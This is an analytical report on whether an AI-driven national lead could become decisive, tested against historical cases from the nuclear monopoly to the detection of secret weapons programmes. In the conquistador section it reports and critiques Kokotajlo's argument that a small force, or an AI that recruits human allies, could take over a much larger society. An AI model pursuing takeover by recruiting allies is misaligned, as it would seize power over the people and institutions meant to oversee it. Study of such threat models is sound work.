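This emphasis on deployment is compatible with Sytsma's model, where deployment is half of the main loop. If deployment matters more than model quality, the country with the best model could fall behind. JPMorganChase describes American strategy as a bet on the most advanced models and Chinese strategy as increasingly a bet on adoption at scale, with cheap, "good enough" open models and exports of Chinese technology. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), which was testimony to a House committee, calls China's approach "full-stack" because it covers everything from chips upwards. Chan said the United States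 would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI.

The evidence suggests that AI models themselves will spread. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American export controls, appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. But according to the companion article to Sytsma's report, such efficiency gains don't close a gap in infrastructure. Good models could become common while most of the hardware to run them stayed in one or two countries.

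### What the wealth could buy

If Fearon is right, even an economic lead that compounded for decades would not be enough to subdue a nuclear state. The United States and South Korea cannot dictate to North Korea, even though their economic advantage over it is, by Winter-Levy's figure, already ten times Sytsma's extreme benchmark.

But great wealth would make it easier to pay for the build-up that Pimpale describes. Even if an interceptor costs ten times as much as the missile it stops, a country with ten times its rival's income can buy one interceptor for each of the rival's missiles while spending the same share of its income. If the leader had a hundred times the follower's income and put a tenth of it into hardware, it would spend as much each year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten years. The leader would still have to build the weapons after becoming rich, which would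 add years of visible construction to the conversion time.

States without nuclear weapons have less protection from a dominant economy, which could buy up their industries or shut them out of its markets. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. A country whose hospitals and factories ran on foreign AI would find such pressure hard to resist. The leader might use these methods to get its way over most of the world without fighting, while the nuclear powers stayed outside its control.

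### Telling a lasting lead from a passing one

Nobody could hide an economy growing at 30% a year. Its factories and power stations would appear in official statistics, and its exports would appear in its trading partners' records. A rival would have trouble interpreting the figures, because a lasting advantage and an ordinary boom can look identical at first. In Sytsma's illustrative cases, all the leads follow the same path during the head start, including the one that later vanishes. Some leads that do compound stay small for a long time. In the 28% of runs that diverged without reaching the hundredfold mark, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30% higher.

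Sytsma recommends watching how fast deployment grows, how much the leader reinvests in hardware and how much its AI improves with use. The readings below are inferences from his model and Davidson's argument about trade.

| Statistic | If the lead is fading | If the lead is compounding |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in growth rates | Shrinks as followers adopt the same AI | Persists or widens after they adopt it |
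| Months a rival takes to match the leader's best model | Fall | Hold steady or rise while progress speeds up |
| Share of income spent on chips, data centres and power | Levels off | Keeps rising as income rises |
| Each country's share of world computing power | Evens out | Tilts further towards the leader |
| Time for the stock of robots to double | Similar in all the major economies | Much shorter in the leader's |
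| Where factories make new robots | Across many trading partners | Mostly inside the leader's bloc |

Some of these figures already exist. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips and China had 15%. This is a fivefold gap, but a single measurement doesn't show whether it is growing or shrinking. On reinvestment, Sytsma estimates that worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was running at about $410 billion a year in late 2025, or 0.4% of world output, and treats 10% of a country's output as the level of a wartime mobilisation. A steady rise towards 10% in one country would be a strong warning. The hardest figure to obtain is how much AI improves through use, because the evidence is in companies' private records.

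A rival that read the figures correctly would still have to choose when to act. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then tries to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and construction. A strong version of this policy prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of runs with one. He concludes that acting early generally matters more than acting forcefully. However, the policy assumes that the follower controls something the leader needs, whereas in the best-known real example, America's export controls on chips, the leader is restricting the follower.

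The fivefold trigger would also be hard to use. The model starts from equality, but average income in the United States is already about seven times that in India on the figures Davidson shows, and no government treats this as an emergency. Governments would learn much only from a change in the gap, and they usually want several years of data before they call a change a trend. Meanwhile, the leader would be supplying its customers with cheaper goods and would have broken no treaty that might justify a response.

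A government that waited for better data would fall further behind a faster-growing rival. A chip factory takes between two and a half and six and a half years to build, by Sytsma's figures. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size, but the rival's grows at 30% a year and the government's at 3%. If the government waits three years to be sure before ordering a factory, the rival's economy will be twice as large as its own when construction begins, and between four and nine times as large when the factory opens.

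## Whether past technologies gave one side lasting dominance

People who expect one country to pull away from the rest often cite the American nuclear monopoly as a precedent. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, likens the present American lead over China in AI to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He admits that the analogy is imperfect, but the monopoly is a well-documented case of a state that was years ahead in a weapon its rivals feared. The documents show that the United States could make little use of that lead.

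### The nuclear monopoly of 1945–49

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. The historian Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the Soviet test came twenty months behind Moscow's own schedule but several years before the CIA thought probable. Four years is a long lead, but the American arsenal grew slowly for most of that time. The table compares the totals that the Department of Energy (1993) declassified with the older estimates in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. Some histories, including Holloway's, use the older numbers, which are up to three times too high.

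| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Combined yield in megatons | Older estimate of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The United States had few atomic bombs during its nuclear monopoly, which ended in 1949. When President Truman learned in 1947 how few there were, a witness recalled that he "looked grim and gray". At that point the country probably had parts for only about seven, none of them assembled. The 1949 stockpile had less than a third of the yield of the largest device the United States tested in 1954. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) cites an estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs, a number the stockpile did not reach until 1951, two years after the monopoly ended.

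Delivering the bombs would have been harder still. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026), a student essay that draws on histories of the air force, counts 22 bombers able to carry an atomic bomb in 1947. Strategic Air Command, which flew them, was at half strength and had no access to the bombs. A civilian commission guarded them and told officers so little that the authors of a 1947 war plan called Broiler assumed they would have at least 100 bombs. In June 1948 there were barely 50. Broiler called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 cities, and air force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions because their planes lacked the range to return. Many crews might not have found their targets, since their target photographs were old and the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949.

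In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country. The war plan the chiefs approved that December expected the Soviet army to overrun western Europe while the bombing went on. The Allies would then have had to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa, much as they had in 1944–45.

This weakness was partly a choice. Truman held the defence budget to about $15 billion a year, partly because he feared that rearmament would provoke the Soviets. A more ruthless government could have built more bombs and bombers sooner. One reader of Grace's guide thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year and replacing the bombs as it used them. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to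 Germany in 1941–42. The second reader has the better case, because the United States had only nine bombs in 1946.

### Why the United States did not strike first

Preventive war was nevertheless a common idea in post-war American planning. Its supporters reasoned that the American advantage would shrink every year, and that a later war would destroy American cities. The military historian Gentile notes that leaders were often cryptic about the idea because attacking first went against a powerful American ideal. In 1950 the air force suspended the head of the Air War College after he spoke more openly about it to a reporter.

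NSC 68, the 1950 strategy paper that called for a large military build-up, rejected preventive war partly for practical reasons. An attack would probably not have forced a surrender, and the Soviet army could have taken western Europe in reply. The paper also objected that many Americans would have found such a war repugnant. By 1954 the United States had far more bombs, but President Eisenhower told a press conference that there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else" against preventive war. He had also considered the death toll, and Pimpale quotes him as saying there weren't "enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

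The United States also gained little by using its atomic monopoly as a threat. In September 1945 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, reportedly told his Soviet counterpart that he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket" if the stalling continued. Stalin had expected such pressure and adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" because he feared that any concession would invite further demands. Negotiations to put atomic energy under international control failed. In 1948 Communists took power in Czechoslovakia and Stalin blockaded West Berlin, and the Soviet bomb programme continued throughout.

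Holloway does credit the American atomic monopoly with making the Soviet leadership both more cautious and more stubborn, and with giving the Americans the confidence to promise to defend western Europe in the NATO treaty of 1949. During the Berlin blockade, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal of resolve, although they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs.

### Superiority without a monopoly

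The American numerical lead was much larger after 1949. The American stockpile grew to 841 weapons by 1952, while the Soviet Union had produced enough plutonium for its second and third bombs only in the last two months of 1949. By 1962, according to Holloway's figures, again the older estimates, the United States had more than 27,000 weapons to the Soviet Union's 3,300, and 203 intercontinental missiles to 36. American bombers also had bases close to the Soviet Union, which had none near America. So the United States was probably closer to being able to disarm the Soviet Union with a first strike in the years after its monopoly ended than at any time during it.

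American officials knew that their nuclear advantage would not last. According to War on the Rocks, military planners under Eisenhower saw nuclear weapons as a "wasting asset" whose value fell as others acquired them. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, who used the same phrase in the title of his study of the period, found that preventive war had more support inside the government than historians had realised. He also found that American leaders became more willing to risk escalation as their build-up took effect in the early 1950s.

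There is little evidence that nuclear superiority won the United States much. Eisenhower believed his nuclear threats had ended the Korean War in 1953, but Russian archives suggest that Stalin's death that March mattered more. In 1955 and 1958 he threatened China over small Taiwanese-held islands near its coast. Both crises subsided, though Mao seems to have wanted to make a political point rather than to take the islands.

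Nuclear weapons did more to protect what the United States and its allies already had than to win them new concessions. Khrushchev twice gave the Western powers six months to accept a new status for West Berlin, and let both deadlines pass. The Cato Institute (2013) observes that nuclear weapons were a cheap way to protect allies while the Soviet arsenal was small and vulnerable. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) disputes the claim that a larger arsenal lets a state extract concessions. It re-examines four crises that proponents of nuclear superiority often cite, from Cuba in 1962 to the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan, and argues that preventing an attack and winning a concession require different kinds of resolve.

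For part of this time, many Americans did not know they were ahead. In 1955 air force intelligence predicted that the Soviets would soon have far more bombers, and after the launch of Sputnik in 1957 there was a similar scare about missiles. Satellite photographs settled the matter only in 1961. By then neither side believed it could strike first and escape retaliation.

Leads in individual technologies were also short. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did so three years later. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, lists other American advances, including smaller warheads, longer-range missiles and better accuracy. The Soviet Union eventually matched them all, and he concludes that the United States could neither sustain its superiority nor take advantage of it.

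### Listening to submarines

In the 1980s many American officials again thought they might be able to disarm the Soviet Union. Pimpale describes a secret 1983 government study, which found that under generous assumptions the new and very accurate MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The United States eventually deployed 50 MX missiles with ten warheads each, which alone were too few to aim one warhead at each silo.

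The United States had a more real advantage in tracking submarines. Soviet submarines were noisy, and the US Navy could follow most of them with microphones on the seabed and quieter submarines of its own. Austin Long and Brendan Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), argue that American intelligence was much better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles than scholars had assumed. The Soviet Union was slow to learn how exposed it was. It learned this partly from John Walker, an American naval officer who sold it secret codes from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. The Soviets then built quieter submarines and kept more of them in Arctic waters near home, where their own navy could protect them.

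In this case, a superpower took years to discover that part of its deterrent was vulnerable and years more to repair it, so both D and R in the earlier inequality were long. The delay was not fatal because the United States never had the other capabilities needed for a disarming strike and never attempted one. Historians still argue about whether the pressure contributed to Soviet concessions at the end of the Cold War.

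Lieber and Press argued in 2006 that the United States was close to nuclear primacy again, this time largely because Russia's forces had decayed. If they were right, the US advantage did not stop Russia from invading Georgia in 2008.

### Small forces that took over large societies

In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo draws the opposite lesson from older history. He has often met the view that nobody could take over the world without more power than everyone else combined. He considers this a simplistic model of military takeovers and thinks the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century refute it.

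Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized a series of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. None of them had much help from home, and their technology was better than their opponents' but far from overwhelming. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo guessed that Cortés had benefited most from steel armour, then horses, steel weapons and guns, but he gave only a 20% chance that this order was exactly right.

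Kokotajlo thinks experience mattered too. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them, given them his equipment and gone home. The Spaniards had earlier conquests to learn from, and they were good at judging which promises they could break and whom they could recruit.

Critics reply that disease and local allies were the main causes of the Spanish conquests. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor, and an epidemic probably helped start the civil war that Pizarro found in Peru. Kokotajlo answered that disease can't have cut the empires' strength by more than about 90%, so a small force up against a society 10,000 times its size would still face odds of 1,000 to one. One critic thought a society that lost nine-tenths of its people would hardly function. If its strength fell by 99.9%, the odds would be only ten to one.

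The allies matter at least as much. By Kokotajlo's own account, 98% of Cortés's army was Native American, so the full army was fifty times the size of the Spanish force. Counting the allies cuts the odds from 10,000 to one to 200 to one, and a 90% loss from disease cuts them further to 20 to one. Those odds are still formidable, but the victory is no longer mysterious. The order of events also supports the critics. The Spaniards fled the Aztec capital in June 1520 with heavy losses, and took it only after smallpox had struck and they had returned with a huge allied army.

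Kokotajlo accepts that allies were essential, and says an AI could recruit human allies in the same way. He also points out that disease played no part in Portugal's success, and he did not change his mind after reading several histories of the conquests. But Portugal captured ports rather than whole empires. Albuquerque failed to capture Aden in 1513, so merchants could still trade through the Red Sea. The Chinese navy defeated Portuguese squadrons in 1521 and 1522, and Chinese gunsmiths copied their cannon.

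The conquistadors were in plain view, which is the most useful detail for the question of warning. Moctezuma's messengers reported on the Spaniards soon after they landed, and Atahualpa let Pizarro march into the mountains to meet him. Both emperors could see how few the strangers were, but neither seems to have expected so small a group to seize a ruler surrounded by his own people.

The East India Company's conquest of India is closer to the corporate takeover that Kokotajlo imagined. The company sent Robert Clive to Bengal to trade and told him to stay out of local politics. In 1757 he defeated the ruler's much larger army at Plassey after persuading one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, to change sides. Within eight years the company was collecting Bengal's taxes. It went on to rule much of India until the British government took over in 1858.

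### Colonial wars and the Gulf War

The gap in weapons was wider in the nineteenth century. The historian Daniel Headrick estimated that Europeans and their descendants controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. He attributed much of this expansion to steamships, quinine and quick-firing guns. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army killed more than 10,000 opponents and lost about 50 men.

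Much of this control lasted for 50 to 150 years, far longer than any nuclear lead. To preserve it, the colonial powers signed a treaty in 1890 that restricted sales of modern firearms across much of Africa. But they were also rivals, and no single empire ever dominated the others, which is partly why Ethiopia and Japan could find suppliers and teachers among them. Ethiopia bought enough rifles and artillery to defeat an Italian army in 1896. Japan gave in to American warships in 1854, then rebuilt its forces on European lines and beat Russia half a century later.

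In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses a more recent example, the Gulf War of 1991, to illustrate what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The decisive equipment was not exotic and included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked in the dark and through dust. Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. That claim, like Kokotajlo's thirty years, depends on how much AI speeds up progress.

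The political scientist Stephen Biddle doubted that technology alone explained the result of the 1991 Gulf War. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), he noted that American marines with older tanks and thinly armoured vehicles also suffered few losses. He attributed much of the outcome to Iraqi mistakes, such as poorly built positions and a failure to post sentries, which left Iraqi troops highly vulnerable to advanced weapons. A more skilful army with the same equipment might have lost far less badly.

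Iraq had more than five months of warning as the coalition assembled, but it could not counter what it saw. The coalition's victory was also limited, since it stopped after freeing Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein governed for another twelve years until a second war removed him. Fearon could accept everything Aschenbrenner says about 1991 and still deny that it applies to China, because China has nuclear weapons and Iraq had none in either war.

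### How fast rivals copy

The harder a military innovation is to adopt, the longer the first country to master it keeps its advantage. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz emphasises two sources of difficulty, the money an innovation takes and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. High costs keep out poor states, and the need for new training, careers and doctrine can stop rich ones as well. Aircraft carriers require both heavy spending and extensive reorganisation, and the Soviet Union, which matched the United States in much else, never had a carrier fleet comparable to the American one.

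Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become harder to copy because they are much more complex. Germany put its first modern battleship into service about three years after Britain's *Dreadnought* of 1906. China's counterpart to the American F-22 stealth fighter entered service twelve years after the F-22, despite extensive cyber espionage, and Gilli and Gilli doubted that it was as good. Much of the necessary knowledge is held by experienced teams and can't be stolen by hacking.

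This finding favours a leader whose advantage depends on complicated hardware, such as the sensors and interceptors in Pimpale's scenario. But complicated hardware also takes the leader longer to build, which lengthens the conversion time. The atomic bomb is an exception to the finding. It was one of the most difficult engineering projects of its day, yet the Soviet Union, with help from spies, copied it in four years because its government was willing to devote almost any resources to the task.

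In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe question whether AI will spread like a weapon. They compare it to electricity, which changed armed forces gradually over several decades through many separate uses. The benefits depended less on making the first breakthrough than on having a broad base of industry and skills. If AI follows this pattern, there will be no single invention to monopolise.

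### Reading the record

The table summarises the main cases. The durations are approximate.

| Case | Size of the lead | How long it lasted | What it achieved | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear monopoly | Sole possession, but few bombs | 4 years | Confidence to defend allies | The Soviet test |
| Superiority after 1949 | About 8 to 1 in weapons by 1962 | 15 years | Protection of West Berlin, few concessions | Soviet missiles and submarines |
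| Submarine tracking | Most Soviet missile submarines | 20 years | No undisputed concession | Spies and quieter submarines |
| Mexico and Peru | Steel, horses and experience | 300 years | Conquest | Wars of independence |
| Portuguese ports | Better ships and guns | 100 years | Control of some trade | Dutch and English competition |
| Colonial empires | Modern guns and steamships | 50–150 years | Rule over most of Africa and much of Asia | World wars and independence movements |
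| Gulf War | 20–30 years of technology | At least 12 years | The liberation of Kuwait | Nothing; the coalition chose to stop |

These cases cannot show how likely an AI lead is to be decisive. Writers picked most of them because the outcome was dramatic and supported a point, and failed expeditions rarely make such lists. Kokotajlo says the conquistadors had few failures, but in 1528 a Spanish force of about 300 marched into Florida and only four are known to have survived. The three nuclear cases also come from a single rivalry between the same two countries, so they are weaker evidence than three independent cases would be. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that policymakers want general lessons from nuclear history, whereas good historians tend to stress context and uncertainty.

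A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. The conquest of Mexico shows that an attacker doesn't have to start out stronger than everyone else combined. The American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s shows that being the only country with a terrifying weapon doesn't necessarily make a rival obey. It is harder to say why the outcomes differed. The leads that brought conquest were all over societies without nuclear weapons, and most were wider than the American lead over the Soviet Union, so we can't separate the protection that nuclear weapons gave from the effect of a narrower gap.

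Separating them would require a nuclear-armed state that was decades behind its opponent. Fearon's example of North Korea comes closest, but the country also borders China, and the United States did not invade it in the fifty years before it had a bomb.

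## Whether past weapons programmes stayed secret

The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in four years partly because it had known about the American bomb programme from the start. Germany, though at war with the United States, knew almost nothing about the programme until Hiroshima. A weapons programme large enough to matter can therefore stay hidden from one rival even when another discovers it.

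### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which developed the American atomic bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost roughly $2 billion between 1942 and 1945. It built towns in Tennessee, Washington state and New Mexico. Early uranium enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the industrial city of Detroit, according to *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). But the project took less than 1% of American war spending, so a few congressional leaders could hide its budget inside larger military bills. Most workers didn't know what they were making. Harry Truman learned the details only when he became president in April 1945.

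Soviet intelligence learned early of the British and American effort to build an atomic bomb. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* dates the first reports to shortly after June 1941, about a year before the US Army took over the work. Later, at least four people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, passed information to Moscow. In 1992 Russia's foreign intelligence service released some of the wartime files, and Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Curious Case of the KGB Plans for the First Atomic Bomb* (1998) calls the amount of detail in them extraordinary.

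In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, guessed without any secret information that Western scientists were working on a bomb. He had noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals, and he wrote to Stalin, according to a profile by Scientific Russia. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet project, later said in a passage that JF Ptak Science Books reproduces that "the complete lack of any American response" to this discovery had helped to convince the Soviets that the bomb work was under way.

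Flerov's letter is probably the best historical example of someone inferring a secret programme from missing publications. The inference required a specialist's knowledge of what the journals should have contained, and Soviet spies could then confirm his guess. The missing publications alone could not have shown him how far the Americans had got.

Early knowledge of the American bomb programme led to only a small Soviet response at first. Stalin started a modest programme in late 1942 or early 1943, and in 1944 its scientific director, Kurchatov, was still writing to the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, about the lack of support. The full effort began only after Hiroshima. In the earlier inequality, the Soviet delay before recognition, D, was close to zero. But the American conversion time, C, was about three years and the Soviet response, R, took eight, so better spying would have made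 no difference.

Germany had no comparable spies, and its physicists had decided by 1942 that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war. In August 1945 the British were holding ten of them in a country house fitted with hidden microphones. Some of the ten at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

The Allies overestimated Germany's progress towards a bomb. German chemists had discovered fission in 1938, and many Allied scientists feared that Germany was ahead. In 1943, Norwegian commandos wrecked a plant that supplied the German project with heavy water. In November 1944, an American team finally found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

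According to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton regards the American intelligence effort against Germany as "immensely successful" and credits the central control of Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project. The effort did reach the right answer, but it did so by following an advancing army and reading the Germans' own files, which is not possible against a rival in peacetime.

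### The Soviet test of 1949

After the war, American officials knew that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb, but they badly misjudged when it would have one. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Groves predicted 20 years and Truman thought the answer was "never". The CIA's analysts thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents, says the analysts overlooked good evidence. American agents had learned that factories in the Soviet zone of Germany were producing distilled calcium, which is used to make uranium metal, but the office that wrote the estimates didn't take this into account.

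The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska, and its filters caught traces of radioactive dust. This was the detection network's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. The navy then found fission products in rainwater, British planes collected more samples north of Scotland, and meteorologists traced the air back to its source. On 20 September, the CIA's analysts issued another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. By 22 September, the air force was confident that the Soviets had set off a plutonium bomb between 26 and 29 August, and Truman announced the test the next day.

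The detection depended a good deal on luck. According to the National Security Archive, the network had been running routinely only since that spring, though that was still about two years before anyone expected to need it. If the Soviets had kept to their own schedule, they would have tested the bomb twenty months earlier, before the network was working.

The warning from the test also came after the Soviet Union had a working bomb. This mattered less because the Soviets had only a handful of usable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, so the Americans still had a few years' notice of an arsenal. A rival would get no such notice of a weapon that needed neither a detectable test nor several years of production.

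Detecting the first Soviet test did not make the rest of the programme much easier to follow. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that the first Soviet thermonuclear device, tested in August 1953, was another shock. Construction of Arzamas-16, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, began in 1946. American eavesdroppers picked up signs of it, but according to the National Security Archive, the first aerial photographs date from February 1960.

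### Germ weapons, broken codes and stealth aircraft

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons far better. In the early 1970s, soon after it signed the treaty that bans such weapons, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially worked on vaccines and other medicines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later said it employed more than 30,000 people. The cover was convincing because growing bacteria for a vaccine takes much the same equipment as growing them for a weapon. The treaty also did not provide for inspections.

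Western governments did have one strong clue from 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, which some prominent American scientists found plausible, and outsiders argued about the cause for ten years. The scale of the programme became clear only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, and the same year President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

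Britain kept an even more valuable secret during the Second World War, when its codebreakers at Bletchley Park read messages that Germany had enciphered with its Enigma machines. About 10,000 people worked there by the end of the war. German officers investigated suspicious losses of ships and submarines several times and concluded each time that the cipher was safe. The British encouraged this mistake by sending reconnaissance planes to convoys before attacking them, so that the crews would blame the planes. Most people in Britain heard about the codebreaking only in 1974, when a retired officer published a book about it. But the Soviet Union knew during the war from its spy John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park.

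Allied codebreaking is a good example of a covert capability, since codebreaking stops working once the victim changes the cipher. It also left Germany almost nothing to observe, because the work used no unusual materials and required no explosion or test flight. The only evidence within Germany's reach was a pattern of setbacks that looked like bad luck.

The United States flew the F-117, the first combat aircraft designed around stealth, for seven years before officially acknowledging it. The aircraft first flew in 1981, entered service in 1983 and remained officially secret until November 1988, when the air force had about fifty. They were kept at a remote base in Nevada and flown mostly at night. The secret was only partial. The defence secretary had announced in 1980 that the United States could make aircraft very hard to detect by radar, and in 1986 a toy company sold a plastic kit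 of what it imagined the plane looked like, though the shape was wrong. A rival could have known for years that such an aircraft probably existed without learning how it worked or how many there were.

### Reactors and enrichment plants

Iraq began a secret uranium enrichment programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Among other methods, it used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the Americans had built during the Manhattan Project and then abandoned as wasteful. Western analysts were watching for purchases of more modern equipment, and few expected anyone to revive the old technique. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site, but they checked only the materials and buildings that Iraq had declared.

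The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much tougher inspections. *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards*, a 1995 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how the Iraqis removed the calutrons before inspectors arrived and invented explanations for what was left. Inspectors wiped dust from the remaining equipment, and laboratory analysis of it helped disprove these explanations. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it might have kept the secret for several more years.

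Syria started building a reactor in its eastern desert around 2001. The builders changed the building's outline with extra walls and a false roof, and ran the cooling pipes underground to a river. Israel obtained photographs of the inside in 2007 and bombed the site that September, apparently not long before the reactor could have started up. Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA about the site only after the bombing (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The IAEA took several more years to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

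Iran's secret sites were discovered sooner. An Iranian dissident group announced the existence of an enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, though Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA. The site was hard to hide because Iran planned to install 47,000 centrifuges, the machines that separate the form of uranium used in weapons. Satellite images suggest that tunnelling at a second site, Fordow, began in 2005, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran's secret site is the missing piece in its nuclear puzzle*. An American official told Fox News that Iran declared Fordow to the IAEA in September 2009 because it had learned that Western agencies knew about the site. The plant was then a few months from completion.

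Fordow was designed for only about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* notes that this was too few to fuel a power reactor but enough, by American estimates, for about one nuclear weapon a year. The number of machines was therefore a strong clue to the plant's likely purpose, but outsiders could not count them from above. The Jerusalem Post's *The art of hiding nuclear enrichment facilities* distinguishes detecting a plant from working out what it does. A tunnel entrance near a military base might lead to centrifuges, missiles or a bunker. American officials said the case against Fordow became clearer only when Iran moved equipment in, which left much less time to respond than if it had been clear from the first photographs of digging.

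A secret plant also needs secret suppliers. According to Ploughshares Fund's *Is Iran concealing other secret nuclear sites?*, Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow implied a hidden conversion plant, mines, and workshops for bomb parts. One analyst thought Iran could not have taken Fordow's uranium from its declared stockpile, because inspectors would have noticed that 7 to 16% of the stockpile was missing. So finding any one of these sites could have led investigators to the others.

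### How often anyone finds hidden sites

Baker lists seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On his account, the IAEA's ordinary inspections missed the secret work in six of them. In the seventh, North Korea, inspectors found that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA later investigated hidden sites in four of these states. Intelligence agencies supplied all or most of the original leads in three of the four. The fourth was Iraq, where inspectors had special powers after the war.

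Even with this detection record, none of the seven states acquired a nuclear weapon while it was still in the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal before acquiring one, and the others abandoned their programmes or had them exposed before they had a bomb. Slow and patchy detection was therefore enough, with help from a war in Iraq and an air strike in Syria. Since the late 1990s, many countries have accepted stronger inspection rules. Baker knows of no major failure under these rules, but he adds that hardly anyone has tested them, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while they applied.

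In 2018 Israeli agents stole the archive of the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons programme of the early 2000s. The archive is a rarer kind of evidence because it covers sites whether or not outsiders had found them, so it gives something close to a true detection rate. According to *Unknown Amad Sites, Prior to the Nuclear Archive Seizure*, by Albright and Burkhard, outsiders had known the location and some of the activities of seven of the 20 main sites before the theft. They had known something about three more but not where they were, and nothing about nine. The location of the remaining site is still unknown.

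These figures make Western intelligence look slightly worse than it was. Albright and Burkhard count Fordow as missed because nobody knew it had begun as part of the weapons plan, but Western agencies had found the site by 2009. Satellites had also photographed another tunnel complex, but nobody had recognised its purpose.

A simple calculation of our own shows why a big programme may still be hard to hide. Suppose that outsiders have a 35% chance of finding any given site, as the seven out of 20 suggest, and that discoveries are independent, as in the earlier calculation for a disarming strike.

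| Number of sites | Chance that outsiders find none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.02% |

Outsiders would almost certainly find at least one site of a programme with twenty, but would probably miss a programme with only one. In practice the discoveries are not independent, because a country with good security may protect all its sites equally well. The chance of finding none of a large programme's sites is therefore higher than the table shows. Finding one site also doesn't reveal how advanced the programme is.

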